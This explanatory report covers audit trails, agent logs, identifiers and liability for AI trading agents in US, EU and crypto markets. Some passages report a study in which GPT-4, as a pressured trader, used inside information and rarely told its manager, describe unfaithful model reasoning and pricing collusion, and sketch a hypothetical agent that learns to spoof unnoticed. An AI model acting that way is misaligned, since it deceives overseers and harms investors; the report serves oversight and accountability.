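Audit trails in the US and EU stock markets show in detail what happened to an order, but neither would reliably show that an AI agent chose it. An audit trail is a time-stamped record that investigators can use to reconstruct orders and trades. The US trail has no entry for the software behind an order. EU reports identify a firm's algorithm by a code, but the firm picks the code, and it need not reveal whether the algorithm learns, which model it runs on or what instructions it had. Investigators need the agent's own log to find that out.

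### One order in the Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a database of orders for US-listed stocks and options, and for shares traded over the counter. Exchanges and brokers both report to it. Suppose a customer's AI agent asks a broker to sell 600 shares. With invented times, the reports might look like this:

| Time | Event | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 10:15:02.104 | Broker receives the order to sell 600 shares | Broker |
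| 10:15:02.120 | Broker sends the order to a dark pool | Broker, and the pool on receipt |
| 10:15:02.350 | 200 shares trade with a hidden buy order | Dark pool |
| 10:15:04.010 | Broker cancels the other 400 | Broker and dark pool |
| 10:15:04.030 | Broker sends 400 shares to an exchange | Broker, and the exchange on receipt |
| 10:15:04.900 | 400 shares trade | Exchange |

The CAT's processor matches the order numbers in neighbouring reports and gives the whole chain a single number, a method that the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls a "daisy chain". An investigator can then trace a trade on the exchange back to the broker's first report.

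A US dark pool reports to the CAT because a broker runs it. The regulator, unlike the public, can therefore see the 400 shares that waited in the pool and never traded there. If a trader places a hidden order in a pool and then moves the price on an exchange, the CAT records both parts of the scheme.

When a broker combines several customers' orders into one, the audit trail may not link the combined order to the originals. Until January 2028, brokers don't have to report that link if their systems don't connect the orders.

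Recorded times are also less exact than they look. Under the SEC's latest proposal, most firms' clocks could differ from the federal standard by up to 50 milliseconds, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two firms' clocks could therefore differ from each other by up to 100 milliseconds. If an agent reacted to another firm's order within ten milliseconds, the recorded times might show the agent acting first.

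### From the flash crash to the CAT

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the CFTC took almost five months to publish their reconstruction of this "flash crash". The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) 20 days after the crash.

Until then, each audit trail had covered only part of the market. In a 1996 settlement, the National Association of Securities Dealers agreed to build one for Nasdaq stocks, and in 2000 a group of options exchanges agreed to build another. The SEC describes combining such sources as "cumbersome, complex, and time-consuming" and prone to error.

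The exchanges did not finish the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) until July 2024. It still leaves out futures, even though the official report on the 2010 flash crash focused on an automated program that sold 75,000 futures contracts.

### From a code to a person

The CAT identifies customers by a code instead of a name. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) explains how the system produces it:

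1. The broker scrambles the customer's social security or taxpayer number and sends only the scrambled value to a separate part of the CAT.
2. That part scrambles the value again to create the customer's code, which the broker never sees.
3. The CAT links the code to the customer's orders.

A customer with accounts at seven brokers has the same code at all of them. That shared code would help expose the earlier spoofing scheme, in which seven agents traded through separate accounts, but only if all seven accounts were in one name. If seven companies held them, the CAT would show seven codes.

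To learn who is behind a code, a regulator has to go through a broker:

1. It looks up the accounts linked to the code and the brokers that reported them.
2. It asks one of those brokers for the account holder's name.
3. If the holder is a company or a fund, it finds out who controls it.

Most requests for data from outside the CAT go through the electronic blue sheet system. A blue sheet gives the customer's name, address, taxpayer number and employer, and the details of each trade. It covers only executed trades, so if a spoofer offers 50,000 shares, buys 500 and cancels the offers, the blue sheet shows only the purchase.

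The CAT is also dropping the ID numbers that the SEC gives to large traders, such as anyone who trades at least two million shares in a day. These numbers link accounts by who makes the trading decisions rather than who owns them. They would help investigators recognise one AI service trading for thousands of customers, each with a different customer code. Regulators can still request the numbers through blue sheets.

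### What changed in 2026

In January, the SEC permanently ended the collection of names, addresses and birth years, and told the CAT's operators to delete those they already held. Brokers had been able to leave out these details for most US individuals since February 2025, and the January order extended this to foreigners and companies. The SEC concluded that storing personal data had become riskier as attackers grew more sophisticated, and that regulators could still get names from brokers.

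In April, the SEC asked the public whether regulators needed the CAT at all, whether a different system should replace it, and who should run and pay for it.

On 20 November, the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613, which makes the exchanges build and run the CAT together. Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs and boost control* that a new Rule 17a-26 would have exchanges and brokers send their data directly to the SEC or a body it chooses. Congress, rather than the industry, would pay for the system. The SEC is taking comments until 25 January 2027 and has not said when it will decide.

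Firms would report substantially the same information as now, so the proposal would not make AI agents easier to identify. It is mainly about who controls and pays for the database.

### Privacy and cost against surveillance

Privacy critics object that the CAT tracks everyone's trading to catch a few offenders. The American Securities Association, a trade group, calls it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposes Americans to warrantless government surveillance and foreign hackers. Deleting the names protects investors more from hackers than from surveillance, because a code still links years of a customer's trades, much as a wallet address does, and a broker can identify the customer in a single reply. Regulators can already use blue sheets to get a suspect's trades, so critics can fairly ask why the government needs a standing record of people it doesn't suspect.

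Randall also reports that a lapse in the SEC's own handling of sensitive data strengthened calls to remove investors' details. The association nevertheless welcomed the November proposal, which would put the database directly under government control.

The cost objection is easier to measure. In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $56 million a year. The exchanges initially budgeted more than $248 million for 2025 and, after cuts, about $156 million for 2026. The SEC fact sheet *Seeking Public Input on the Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) attributes part of the growth to heavier trading than the agency had expected. The industry has also fought over who should pay. In July 2025, the large trading firm Citadel Securities and a trade group persuaded a federal court to invalidate the funding plan, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding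 Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025).

The case for using the CAT in surveillance is that regulators often have to find a pattern before they have a suspect. The CAT is the only source that shows them orders across all US stock and options venues, including the cancelled orders that reveal spoofing. Blue sheets could not replace it, because they omit cancelled orders and a regulator has to know what to ask for.

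The CAT's cost also looks smaller relative to the amount of data it collects. It took in 154 trillion events in 2024, and at that volume, this year's budget comes to about a dollar per million events. The New York Stock Exchange, writing for a group of exchanges, argued that removing the customer codes would raise costs elsewhere because brokers would have to answer more blue sheet requests.

On this evidence, the January order was a reasonable compromise. Without names, each investigation takes longer, but surveillance software can still link accounts that belong to the same customer. Removing the codes would do much more damage. SIFMA (2026), the main trade group for US brokers, proposes replacing blue sheets for stocks and listed options with a secure central system for requesting account details. That could recover some of the lost time without putting names back in the CAT.

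### EU reports name the algorithm

Under the EU's MiFID II package of rules, in force since 2018, investment firms report their trades to national regulators by the end of the next working day. A technical standard called RTS 22 sets out what each report contains. Unlike CAT records, these reports identify individual customers by name, birth date and an official number.

The reports also record who within the firm made the investment decision and who was responsible for executing it. If an algorithm did either, the firm enters an identifier for the algorithm. Each set of computer code or trading strategy needs its own identifier, and the firm has to use it consistently.

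Another standard, RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to record every material change to their trading software, including what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. An investigator who finds the same algorithm code on a series of suspicious trades can therefore ask the firm for that algorithm's change history. A US investigator would first have to ask the firm which software placed the orders.

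ESMA, the EU's markets authority, asked in June 2025 how to simplify its overlapping reporting requirements, so the EU rules may change. According to Ren and colleagues, ESMA's briefing on algorithmic trading also keeps firms fully responsible for algorithms they get from others and extends expectations about governance and explainability to AI. By contrast, US bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their new guidance on managing model risk in April 2026.

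### Would either system recognise a learning agent?

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would not show that an AI agent traded. The SEC's list of an order's material terms includes the security, price, size, order type and any special handling instructions, but not the model or prompt that produced the order. Exchanges also report whether traders had switched on a setting that blocks trades with themselves. That could help in a wash-trading case, but it would not show whether the trader was a person, a bot or an AI agent.

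When customers use their own AI agents, the best clue that an agent traded is probably the separate account that a broker such as Robinhood provides for it. Once the broker identifies which accounts are for agents, their trades should be easy to isolate.

The EU's algorithm code would help identify a firm's own agent, but it doesn't show whether the algorithm follows fixed rules or learns. It is also unclear when a learning agent needs a new code. If a firm retrains its agent every night on the day's trades, the program stays the same but the numbers that determine its behaviour change. If the firm keeps one code all year, an investigator can't tell from the reports which of about 250 versions made a trade. Revising an agent's prompt raises the same problem, because it can change the strategy without changing any software.

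The code also covers only decisions made within the reporting firm. If a broker's customer uses an AI agent, the broker reports the customer's order, but the report doesn't show that software made the decision.

| What an investigator wants to know | CAT | EU transaction report | Complete agent log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which orders did the trader cancel? | Yes | No, but venues keep order records | Yes |
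| Who is the customer? | Code only | Yes | Yes, if it names the principal |
| Did an algorithm choose the trade? | No | Only a firm's own algorithm | Yes |
| Which model version and prompt? | No | Only if each has its own code | Yes |
| Why did it trade? | No | No | Partly |

### What an agent's log would have to contain

In the invented case from Ren and colleagues, a doctored headline about Nvidia led an agent to buy 3,000 shares in two purchases. To explain the second purchase, on day 5, a reviewer would need records of:

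- **Inputs.** The log shows the headline, the feed that delivered it and its time of arrival. The reviewer can then discover that the original news source never published it.
- **Memory.** The agent stored a favourable view of Nvidia on day 1 and read it again on days 3 and 5.
- **Configuration.** The log identifies the model version, prompt and settings in use on each day.
- **Intent and authority.** The log links the order to the agent's stated reason and to the check that the trade was within its mandate.
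- **Human decisions.** The log shows who approved the purchase, or overrode an objection to it.
- **Outside records.** In the example, the broker's statement shows 2,800 shares although the agent's own books show 3,000.

Ren and colleagues looked for five of these elements in the research on trading agents: time-stamped inputs, stated reasons, the link from order to intent, the model's configuration, and human intervention. The most any study recorded was three. These are research systems, so trading firms may keep better logs.

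Even a thorough log can be hard to interpret. In a test of failed runs involving several agents, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

A language model can write a convincing reason for a trade, but that reason is also model output and may not describe how the model reached its decision. Training can make these explanations less accurate, because rewarding a model for profitable trades also rewards whatever reasoning text came before them, whether or not it was accurate.

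In an experiment that Ren and colleagues review, GPT-4 played a stock trader who was pressed for results and then given inside information. In most runs it traded on the information, and it rarely told its manager why. An investigator who relied on its explanation would usually have missed the offence.

Reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable test for collusion either. In another study, the most collusive model's output included explicit statements in favor of cooperating, but its reasoning did not faithfully reflect its decisions. The model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level.

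A better test is to rerun the agent with one input changed. If the agent buys Nvidia in 80 of 100 reruns with the headline and in 15 of 100 without it, the headline clearly affected the decision, whatever reason the agent gave. A single rerun would prove little, because the same model can decide differently on identical inputs. In more than 4,700 reruns of agents on finance tasks, leading models repeated themselves 50% to 96% of the time. Smaller models were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate.

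A rerun also requires the original model, complete with its memory and settings, and a vendor's update may have put that out of reach.

Firms can check whether an agent had permission to trade without relying on what the agent reports. In one design, the agent can only propose a trade, and a separate fixed program checks the mandate and approvals before issuing a permit for that exact trade. Such a system also records who authorised each order. In a test with 36 unauthorised trades, an agent with direct access accepted all 36, one with the rules in its prompt accepted 20, and the separated design accepted none. The separated design also allowed all eight legitimate trades. This was a small test of the mechanism.

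### Logs that a firm can't secretly rewrite

A firm under investigation might be tempted to edit its agent's log. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable by using a hash function, which turns any record into a short fingerprint. Changing even one letter of the record produces a different fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

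Here *h*ₙ is the fingerprint after entry *n*, and H is the hash function. Suppose the firm sends the latest fingerprint to its regulator every evening. If the firm later deletes the headline from day 1, all the following fingerprints change and no longer match the ones the regulator holds. The regulator can detect the change without storing the log.

The method protects only what the firm recorded. The firm could still leave out an order, write a false entry or edit the day's log before sending the fingerprint. Receipts from other parties make this harder. For example, if the broker signs a receipt for every order, an investigator can compare the receipts with the log and find any missing orders.

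### Zero-knowledge audits

An audit could expose trading strategies that firms want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets a firm show that a statement about its data is true without revealing the data.

The firm first publishes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. It hides a number but prevents the firm from changing it later. In one common scheme, the commitment to a trade of *v* shares is

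*C* = *g*ᵛ × *h*ʳ,

where *g* and *h* are fixed public values in a special kind of arithmetic and *r* is a secret random number. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the total:

*C*₁ × *C*₂ = *g*^(*v*₁ + *v*₂) × *h*^(*r*₁ + *r*₂).

If an agent buys 300 shares and then 200, the firm can reveal the total of 500 and the sum of the two random numbers. An auditor can check these against the commitments without learning the size of either trade. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the total is below a limit of 1,000 without revealing the total.

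In principle, a firm could do the same with an AI model. It would commit to the model's weights in advance, then prove to an auditor, without revealing the model, that this exact model produced a disputed order from the logged inputs.

The proof would not show that the inputs were genuine or that the order was lawful. Proving a large model's calculation also takes much more computing than running the model. If a vendor hosts the model, the vendor would have to produce the proof. The commitment would also have to cover any random choices the model made, or the firm could rerun the model until it got a convenient answer.

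A regulator that can demand the model and test it directly has less need for these proofs than a venue operator or another trader, who cannot. Neither the CAT nor the EU reporting rules require such proofs.

### What crypto venues lack

The CAT covers listed stocks and options and over-the-counter shares, so it doesn't record an ordinary bitcoin trade. No equivalent database tracks orders across crypto exchanges, and no shared identifier links a customer's accounts on different exchanges. In a scheme like the one at Mango Markets, where the trader drove up a token's price elsewhere to borrow against it, investigators have to piece together evidence from separate companies and blockchains.

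Records of cancelled orders are a particular weakness, because a regulator investigating spoofing on a centralised exchange depends on the exchange having kept them. The EU's crypto law, MiCA, requires trading platforms to keep order data available to regulators for at least five years, but it does not require daily reports like those for shares.

A blockchain is a tamper-evident log, but it records only the transactions that reach it. It doesn't preserve pending orders that traders withdrew, or show when an order was first sent. Ethereum adds transactions in batches about 12 seconds apart, and the record shows their sequence within a batch but not how long each one waited. This is too coarse to show which of two agents acted first when they react to each other in milliseconds.

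An AI agent's operator could publish a cryptographic hash of the agent's log on a blockchain for a few cents. Anyone with the log could then check that it existed at that time and had not changed since. But an investigator would still need to get the log, and could not tell from a wallet address whom to ask for it.

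## How would identifiers for AI agents work, and what are the objections?

An agent identifier is a credential that marks a party as an AI agent and links it to information such as who its principal or developer is. Identifiers would mainly help investigators trace an order to the principal behind it. They would not by themselves detect collusion, because agents can hold back from competing as easily with valid credentials as without them. Most designs are still proposals or prototypes.

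### Four facts and who could vouch for them

A digital credential is a statement that an issuer has signed with a secret key. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check who signed it and whether someone has altered it since. The check doesn't show that the statement is true, so a credential is only as reliable as the issuer's knowledge. An identifier might carry four facts about an agent, and no single issuer is well placed to confirm them all.

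| Fact | Possible issuer | What a venue would check | When to revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| The party is an AI agent | The firm that runs the agent | The firm's signature | When the agent shuts down |
| Its model and version | The developer, with the cloud provider confirming what is running | The cloud provider's signed report | Whenever the model changes |
| Its principal | A bank, broker or exchange that has seen identity papers | The signature and a list of cancelled credentials | When the issuer closes the account or finds the papers were false |
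| What it may do | The principal, usually through a broker | Each order against the limits | When the limits expire or the principal withdraws them |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work similarly. Developers would build the systems that issue credentials, and the firms running the agents would renew the credentials when a model changes. Cloud platforms would tie each credential to one computing environment, so a stolen one wouldn't work elsewhere.

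A credential can identify a party as an AI agent, but a missing credential doesn't prove that the party is a person, because an agent might not show one.

A credential that records an agent's model and version is hard to keep current, because a firm that retrains its agent every night would need a new one each time. The model and version also reveal little about conduct, because the same model behaves differently with different instructions. *AgentDID* (2026) would let qualified issuers certify an agent's abilities, and its sample credential gives a score of 0.785 on a test of planning and tool use. A venue worried about spoofing would learn almost nothing from that score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) accordingly treats reliability as a separate claim from identity and authority.

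### An ID for each session

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifiers, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs, as ways to learn where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a second paper from that year, works out what an ID might contain. It proposes giving one to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session. It compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up its maintenance history. If a thousand customers run trading agents on the same model, each agent would have its own ID, which matters because an attacker might hijack one agent and leave the other 999 unaffected.

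The ID would combine a unique string with attributes, such as the name of the firm running the agent, past incidents, and links to any agents it has created. Different parties could see different attributes. For example, a counterparty might see a safety certificate, while only a government authority could see the user's name. The researchers warn that it is hard to stop anyone who learns the name from passing it on.

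An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge one in an issuer's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, and digital signatures prevent forgery. To stop someone from using another agent's ID, the system has to tie the ID to what the agent does, for example by having the agent sign every order with its own secret key.

Chan and colleagues recommend only "limited experimentation", but they consider financial transactions one of the strongest cases for it. Services could limit how often agents without IDs make requests, but should still give them access.

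### Delegating authority to an agent

Authenticated delegation gives the agent its own credential, which records who authorised it and for what. With a broker, it might work as follows:

1. The customer logs in and proves who they are.
2. The customer sets limits, such as trading up to $5,000 of listed shares a day until Friday.
3. The broker issues a credential that links the agent to the customer and lists the limits.
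4. The agent signs each order with its own key, and the broker checks the signature and the limits before accepting the order.

The common alternative to identifiers is for customers to share their passwords with agents. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that this leaves gaps in accountability, particularly for financial transactions, because the agent's actions then look the same as the customer's.

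South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, argue that agents need their own credentials, permissions and audit trails because the same agent may act for a user at one moment and independently at the next. *AI Identity* (2026) describes one scheme, AIMS, whose credentials bind an agent to its owner and produce an auditable chain back to a human principal.

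A valid delegation shows that the principal permitted a type of trade, not that the principal wanted a particular one. Asking for approval of every trade doesn't fully solve this because, as NIST points out, people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without thinking. A record of approval may therefore be weak evidence of what the principal understood.

### What NIST has done since February 2026

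Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out NIST's plans in a draft concept paper. It proposes to explore how existing security standards could do four main jobs:

- **Identification:** telling agents apart from people, so that a system can control what each may do.
- **Authorization:** granting rights to an agent and enforcing them.
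- **Delegation:** linking an agent to a particular user.
- **Logging:** linking each action to the agent that took it.

The paper consists mostly of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. It creates no obligations. It covers only agents inside organisations and leaves "external agents from untrusted sources" for possible later work. Most agents on an open marketplace or a blockchain exchange fall into that excluded group.

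The comment period closed on 2 April. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk scheduled for 10 November. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page still lists a draft project description as forthcoming.

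The August blog post drew on the comments, and a second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October. NIST plans to demonstrate agent identification with commercial products and publish a practical guide, but appears to have done neither by early December. The August post acknowledges that consumers' agents are a harder problem than a company's own, because businesses have little control over how consumers' agents identify themselves.

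### A sealed name that a court can open

An agent could hide its principal from the other side of a trade while letting the authorities find out later. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests limiting access to users' names in this way, and cryptographers have long had a tool for it, the group signature. Suppose an invented trading firm, Alder, uses a design of this kind:

1. Alder shows its identity papers to its bank, which issues a credential to Alder's agent.
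2. For each trade, the agent encrypts Alder's name. A court and a regulator each hold half of the key that can decrypt it.
3. The agent attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed name is the one the bank checked and that the order is within the agent's limits.
4. The counterparty checks the proof, and the venue stores the sealed name with the trade.

The agent encrypts the name afresh each time, so nobody can tell from the sealed names that two trades came from the same firm. Without the proof, Alder could seal a false name and nobody would find out until an investigation.

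Suppose a token jumps from 10 cents to 40 cents and collapses within an hour. Surveillance software flags the event, and the venue's records show that 30 trades near the peak account for most of the selling. The regulator persuades a court to unseal the names behind those trades, and nine of the trades turn out to be Alder's. The regulator can then demand Alder's logs and question its staff.

The investigation has also exposed the traders behind the other 21 trades, some of whom may simply have sold at a good time. The sealed name is only as reliable as the bank's checks. If Alder is a shell company, investigators still have to find out who owns it.

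### When agents hire other agents

Suppose the price rose because of false posts on social media. Alder's trading agent had hired a marketing agent that belongs to another firm, Birch. The marketing agent created a helper to write the posts. An investigator would work backwards:

1. The posts carry the helper's ID, which links to the marketing agent that created it.
2. A court opens the marketing agent's sealed name, which is Birch.
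3. Birch's records contain a signed order for up to $500 of promotion. It came from an agent whose sealed name is Alder.
4. Messages and logs from both firms show whether Alder's agent asked for false claims or Birch's agents invented them.

The records need to distinguish creating an agent from hiring one. The helper acts under Birch's authority, while Birch is a contractor working for Alder. A chain that listed all three agents under Alder would make it look as if Alder had authorised every post.

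Authority should also shrink as it passes down the chain. If the marketing agent has $500 to spend, it shouldn't be able to authorize its helper to spend $600. NIST mentions a specification called Transaction Tokens, which is meant to carry such limits from one agent to the next.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for a separate ID for every running copy of an agent, along with logs of messages and hand-offs. If Birch ran 50 identical helpers under one ID, investigators couldn't tell which one wrote a post.

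The chain breaks wherever an agent fails to record a hand-off. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that no method existed for determining when one agent had created another. If the marketing agent had paid an unregistered helper from an unknown wallet, the investigator would have the posts and perhaps the payment, but no signed link between them.

### AgentValve: limiting losses without names

Identification helps after a fraud. AgentValve, a prototype by Zhang and colleagues, is designed to limit in advance how much buyers can lose to fraudulent sellers, without identifying anyone. It is also meant to withstand the kind of fake reviews found in the ERC-8004 registries.

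AgentValve replaces review scores with amounts of trust. Each agent trusts certain others up to a fixed sum, and a buyer can pay a seller only if a path of trust between them can support the payment. For a $5 purchase, it works as follows:

1. The buyer trusts a third agent for at least $5, and that agent trusts the seller for at least $5.
2. A program on the blockchain sends $5 from the buyer to the seller and reserves $5 of trust on both links.
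3. If the buyer is satisfied, the program releases the reserved trust and adds $5 of direct trust from the buyer to the seller.
4. If the buyer complains, the reserved $5 of trust disappears permanently from both links. The program doesn't refund the money.
5. If the buyer is neutral or doesn't respond in time, the program releases the trust but adds none.

Every path from an honest buyer to a dishonest seller has to cross from the honest agents to the attacker's. At any moment, therefore,

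honest agents' possible loss ≤ total trust that honest agents place in the attacker's agents.

Suppose two honest agents each trust one of the attacker's agents for $10. The limit is then $20, even if the attacker creates 10,000 more identities that trust one another for $1,000 each. A rule that allowed $20 for every well-reviewed identity would put $200,000 at risk.

A new seller can get its first trust from a "TrustRoot", an agent that the system assumes to be honest. To receive $50 of trust, the seller pays a non-refundable $50, so creating extra identities doesn't produce free trust. The design also assumes that the blockchain is secure and that honest buyers settle their feedback before the deadline.

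An attacker could instead pose as a buyer and use false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. Zhang and colleagues prove that the trust destroyed is at most the amount the attacker has paid honest agents, multiplied by one less than the maximum number of links in a path. If paths are limited to six links, an attacker who has paid honest agents $100 could destroy at most $500 of trust.

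In tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, possible losses stayed at the limit. The researchers placed the new identities behind a fixed amount of trust that the identities could not increase, so the result mostly confirms that the software matches the proof.

This protection also makes AgentValve refuse many honest payments. In a test on a trust network of 1,055 participants, built from Ethereum transactions, only 50 of 100 payments went through, even with the most generous path limits tested. Of the 50 that failed, 44 had too little trust behind them by any route. In denser simulated networks of up to 8,192 agents, nearly all payments succeeded when the program could combine several paths.

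Approving a payment over a single direct link costs between $0.04 and $0.21 on Ethereum. That might be acceptable for a $50 purchase but not for the ten-cent risk score in the earlier example.

The limit also applies to losses at any one moment, not to total losses over time. A seller could deliver ten honest $10 services to the same buyer, earn $100 of direct trust, and then cheat on a $100 sale. A buyer who doesn't notice the fraud before the deadline restores the trust by default, so the seller can cheat again. And AgentValve covers only purchases from a chosen seller, so it wouldn't protect someone who buys a token at a manipulated price.

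### Would honest traders lose their cover?

If the pension fund in the earlier example used an agent whose credential read "may buy 400,000 shares by Friday", the fund would reveal the purchase it wanted to hide.

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, makes a broader version of this objection after a November meeting of the internet standards body IETF. An agent's instructions can reveal what someone is trying to achieve and under what constraints, as well as what they did. Flanagan is particularly worried about identifiers that let different services link one person's activities. But an agent can prove its authority without naming the person who granted it, as Flanagan also points out. In the sealed-name design, a counterparty learns only that the order is within the limits.

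Splitting the key between two institutions makes theft or misuse harder but not impossible. Anyone who obtained both halves could reveal who was behind years of trades, a risk similar to the one that led the SEC to remove names from the Consolidated Audit Trail.

Sealed names would also prevent agents from building a reputation, because each trade would appear to come from a stranger. AgentValve, by contrast, requires a lasting label and a public record of who trusts whom. In trading, though, the loss of reputation has a benefit, because colluding agents would find it harder to police one another.

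### Stolen, rented and missing credentials

Many online credentials are "bearer tokens", which work for anyone who holds them, like cash. NIST recommends credentials that expire quickly, allow only specific actions and require the holder to prove possession of a secret key. A thief who copies such a credential without the key can't use it. In September, NIST (2026) completed its general guidelines on protecting tokens.

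Revocation also has to be fast. An agent that places ten orders a second can place 6,000 in the ten minutes it might take someone to cancel its credential. Companies including Okta and Cloudflare called for verifiable credentials and "machine-speed revocation" in response to a separate NIST request, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

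None of this stops someone from renting out a credential. A manipulator could pay 50 students $100 each to register agents in their own names and run the manipulator's software. For $5,000, the manipulator would have 50 verified principals, all with valid credentials and the right keys. An investigator who opened a sealed name would find a student. That is still better than finding an unknown wallet, because the investigator can ask the student where the money came from.

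Agents that never register leave a larger gap. The proposal to slow down agents without IDs works poorly if the limit applies to each account. With a limit of $100 a day per unregistered wallet, an agent with 1,000 wallets can still move $100,000 a day.

Identifiers would be easiest to enforce on stock exchanges, but investigators need them least there because brokers already know their customers. An unregistered agent would conceal only that software chose the trade. A blockchain exchange runs on a program that accepts any wallet. Its developers could require a credential, but traders who didn't want one could move to a pool that didn't require it.

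### Who controls the issuers?

*InterSAGE* (2026) illustrates how much power an issuer could have. It proposes an identity card for every agent, signed by a single Global Agent Registry:

card = signature by the registry of (agent's identifier, agent's public key, maximum permissions).

Whoever runs the registry could shut a firm's agents out of every market that requires the card, or cap what they may do there. Anyone who stole the registry's signing key could forge convincing cards. *Visibility into AI Agents* lists concentration of power among the concerns about its own proposals. The danger would be greater if the issuer also ran trading agents, because it could favour them, much as Barclays gave its own trading desk a better rating in its dark pool.

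Several competing issuers would limit the power of each one, but dishonest principals would choose whichever made the fewest checks. Venues would then have to decide which issuers to accept, which would give the venues power too. AgentValve needs no central operator to approve each agent, but whoever sets it up chooses the TrustRoots and how much trust they can hand out at the start.

### Several agents under one principal

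In the earlier spoofing example, seven agents split one scheme among seven accounts. Giving each agent its own ID wouldn't reveal the link between them, and fresh sealed names would hide it completely.

One solution is to give each principal a code that is the same for all its agents on one venue, but different on other venues and on other days:

code = H(principal's secret number, venue, date),

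where H is a hash function like the one used for tamper-evident logs. The venue operator could add up orders with the same code and apply its spoofing rule to the total, or block trades between agents that share a code. It wouldn't need to know the principal's name. The issuer would have to make sure that each principal had only one secret number, and each agent would have to prove that it had calculated the code correctly.

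The operator should hide the codes from other traders, who could otherwise use them to piece together a pension fund's large order. Users would then have to trust the operator with valuable information, and ITG's users had reason to regret doing so. The codes also can't link trades on different venues, and a trader using seven shell companies would still have seven codes.

### Valid credentials and collusion

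If the two Q-learning agents that colluded in the simulations had each carried a full set of credentials, investigators would have seen two registered agents with different principals, both trading within their limits. The evidence of collusion was in their profits and how they reacted to prices, neither of which is among the four facts in an identifier.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes adding an agent's behaviour to its identity, alongside its algorithm, cryptographic proof, and the people responsible for it. A record of past behaviour might show that different software had started using a credential. But collusion happens between agents, so even a detailed profile of each one might not reveal it.

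Identifiers could still narrow the search. If 200 of 1,400 accounts belong to registered agents, a regulator looking for collusion between agents has 19,900 pairs to test instead of about 979,000. If the test wrongly flags 1% of honest pairs, the regulator would get about 200 false alerts instead of almost 9,800. The regulator could also look more closely at pairs that share a model and version, since similar algorithms collude more easily in simulations. However, agents whose principals want them to collude have the strongest reason to stay off the register, and a search limited to registered agents would miss them.

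## Who is liable when an AI agent manipulates a market and no person meant it to?

In the United States, possibly nobody would be liable for the manipulation itself, because the main offences require that a person intended it or recklessly ignored the danger. The firm that ran the agent could still be liable for supervising it badly. In the European Union, regulators can fine a firm for the effect of its orders without proving intent. No court appears to have ruled on a trading agent that devised a manipulation by itself, so these answers are inferred from older rules.

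### An agent that learns to spoof

Take an invented trading firm, Cedar, which invests money for a client named Nora. Cedar's agent runs on another company's model, and its only instruction is to maximise profit. After a few weeks, it settles into a routine with a stock quoted at $20.00 to $20.02:

1. It posts bids for 20,000 shares just below the best price.
2. Other traders read the bids as a sign of demand, and the quotes rise by three cents.
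3. The agent sells 1,000 shares it already holds, for $30 more than they would have fetched before.
4. It cancels the bids.

The routine earns $6,000 a day from 200 rounds. Nobody at Cedar suggested it, and nobody has noticed it. The story is plausible, since a simulated trader in Byrd's 2022 work learned to spoof while pursuing profit.

### Whose intent counts in the US?

Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and the SEC's Rule 10b-5 ban manipulative and deceptive devices in share trading. The Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that a violation requires scienter, meaning an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Lower courts also accept recklessness, which usually means ignoring a danger so obvious that the person must have known about it. Section 9(a)(2) of the same act is narrower, covering trading "for the purpose of inducing" others to buy or sell.

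For futures, the Commodity Exchange Act bans spoofing by name and defines it as placing an order "with the intent to cancel" it before it trades. A separate rule, 180.1, covers intentional or reckless manipulation. LexBlog's *Agents at the gate* (2026), an article by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, points out that these provisions presuppose a person who can have the required state of mind. In December 2024, staff at the CFTC, the US futures regulator, reminded firms that existing rules apply to AI but did not explain how the intent requirements would apply.

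In one sense, Cedar's agent intends to cancel its large bids. An engineer could freeze the agent, run it 1,000 times and find that it cancels them in 990 runs. Prosecutors would use a similar record against a human trader. But the agent isn't a legal person, so they would have to show that somebody at Cedar had that intent.

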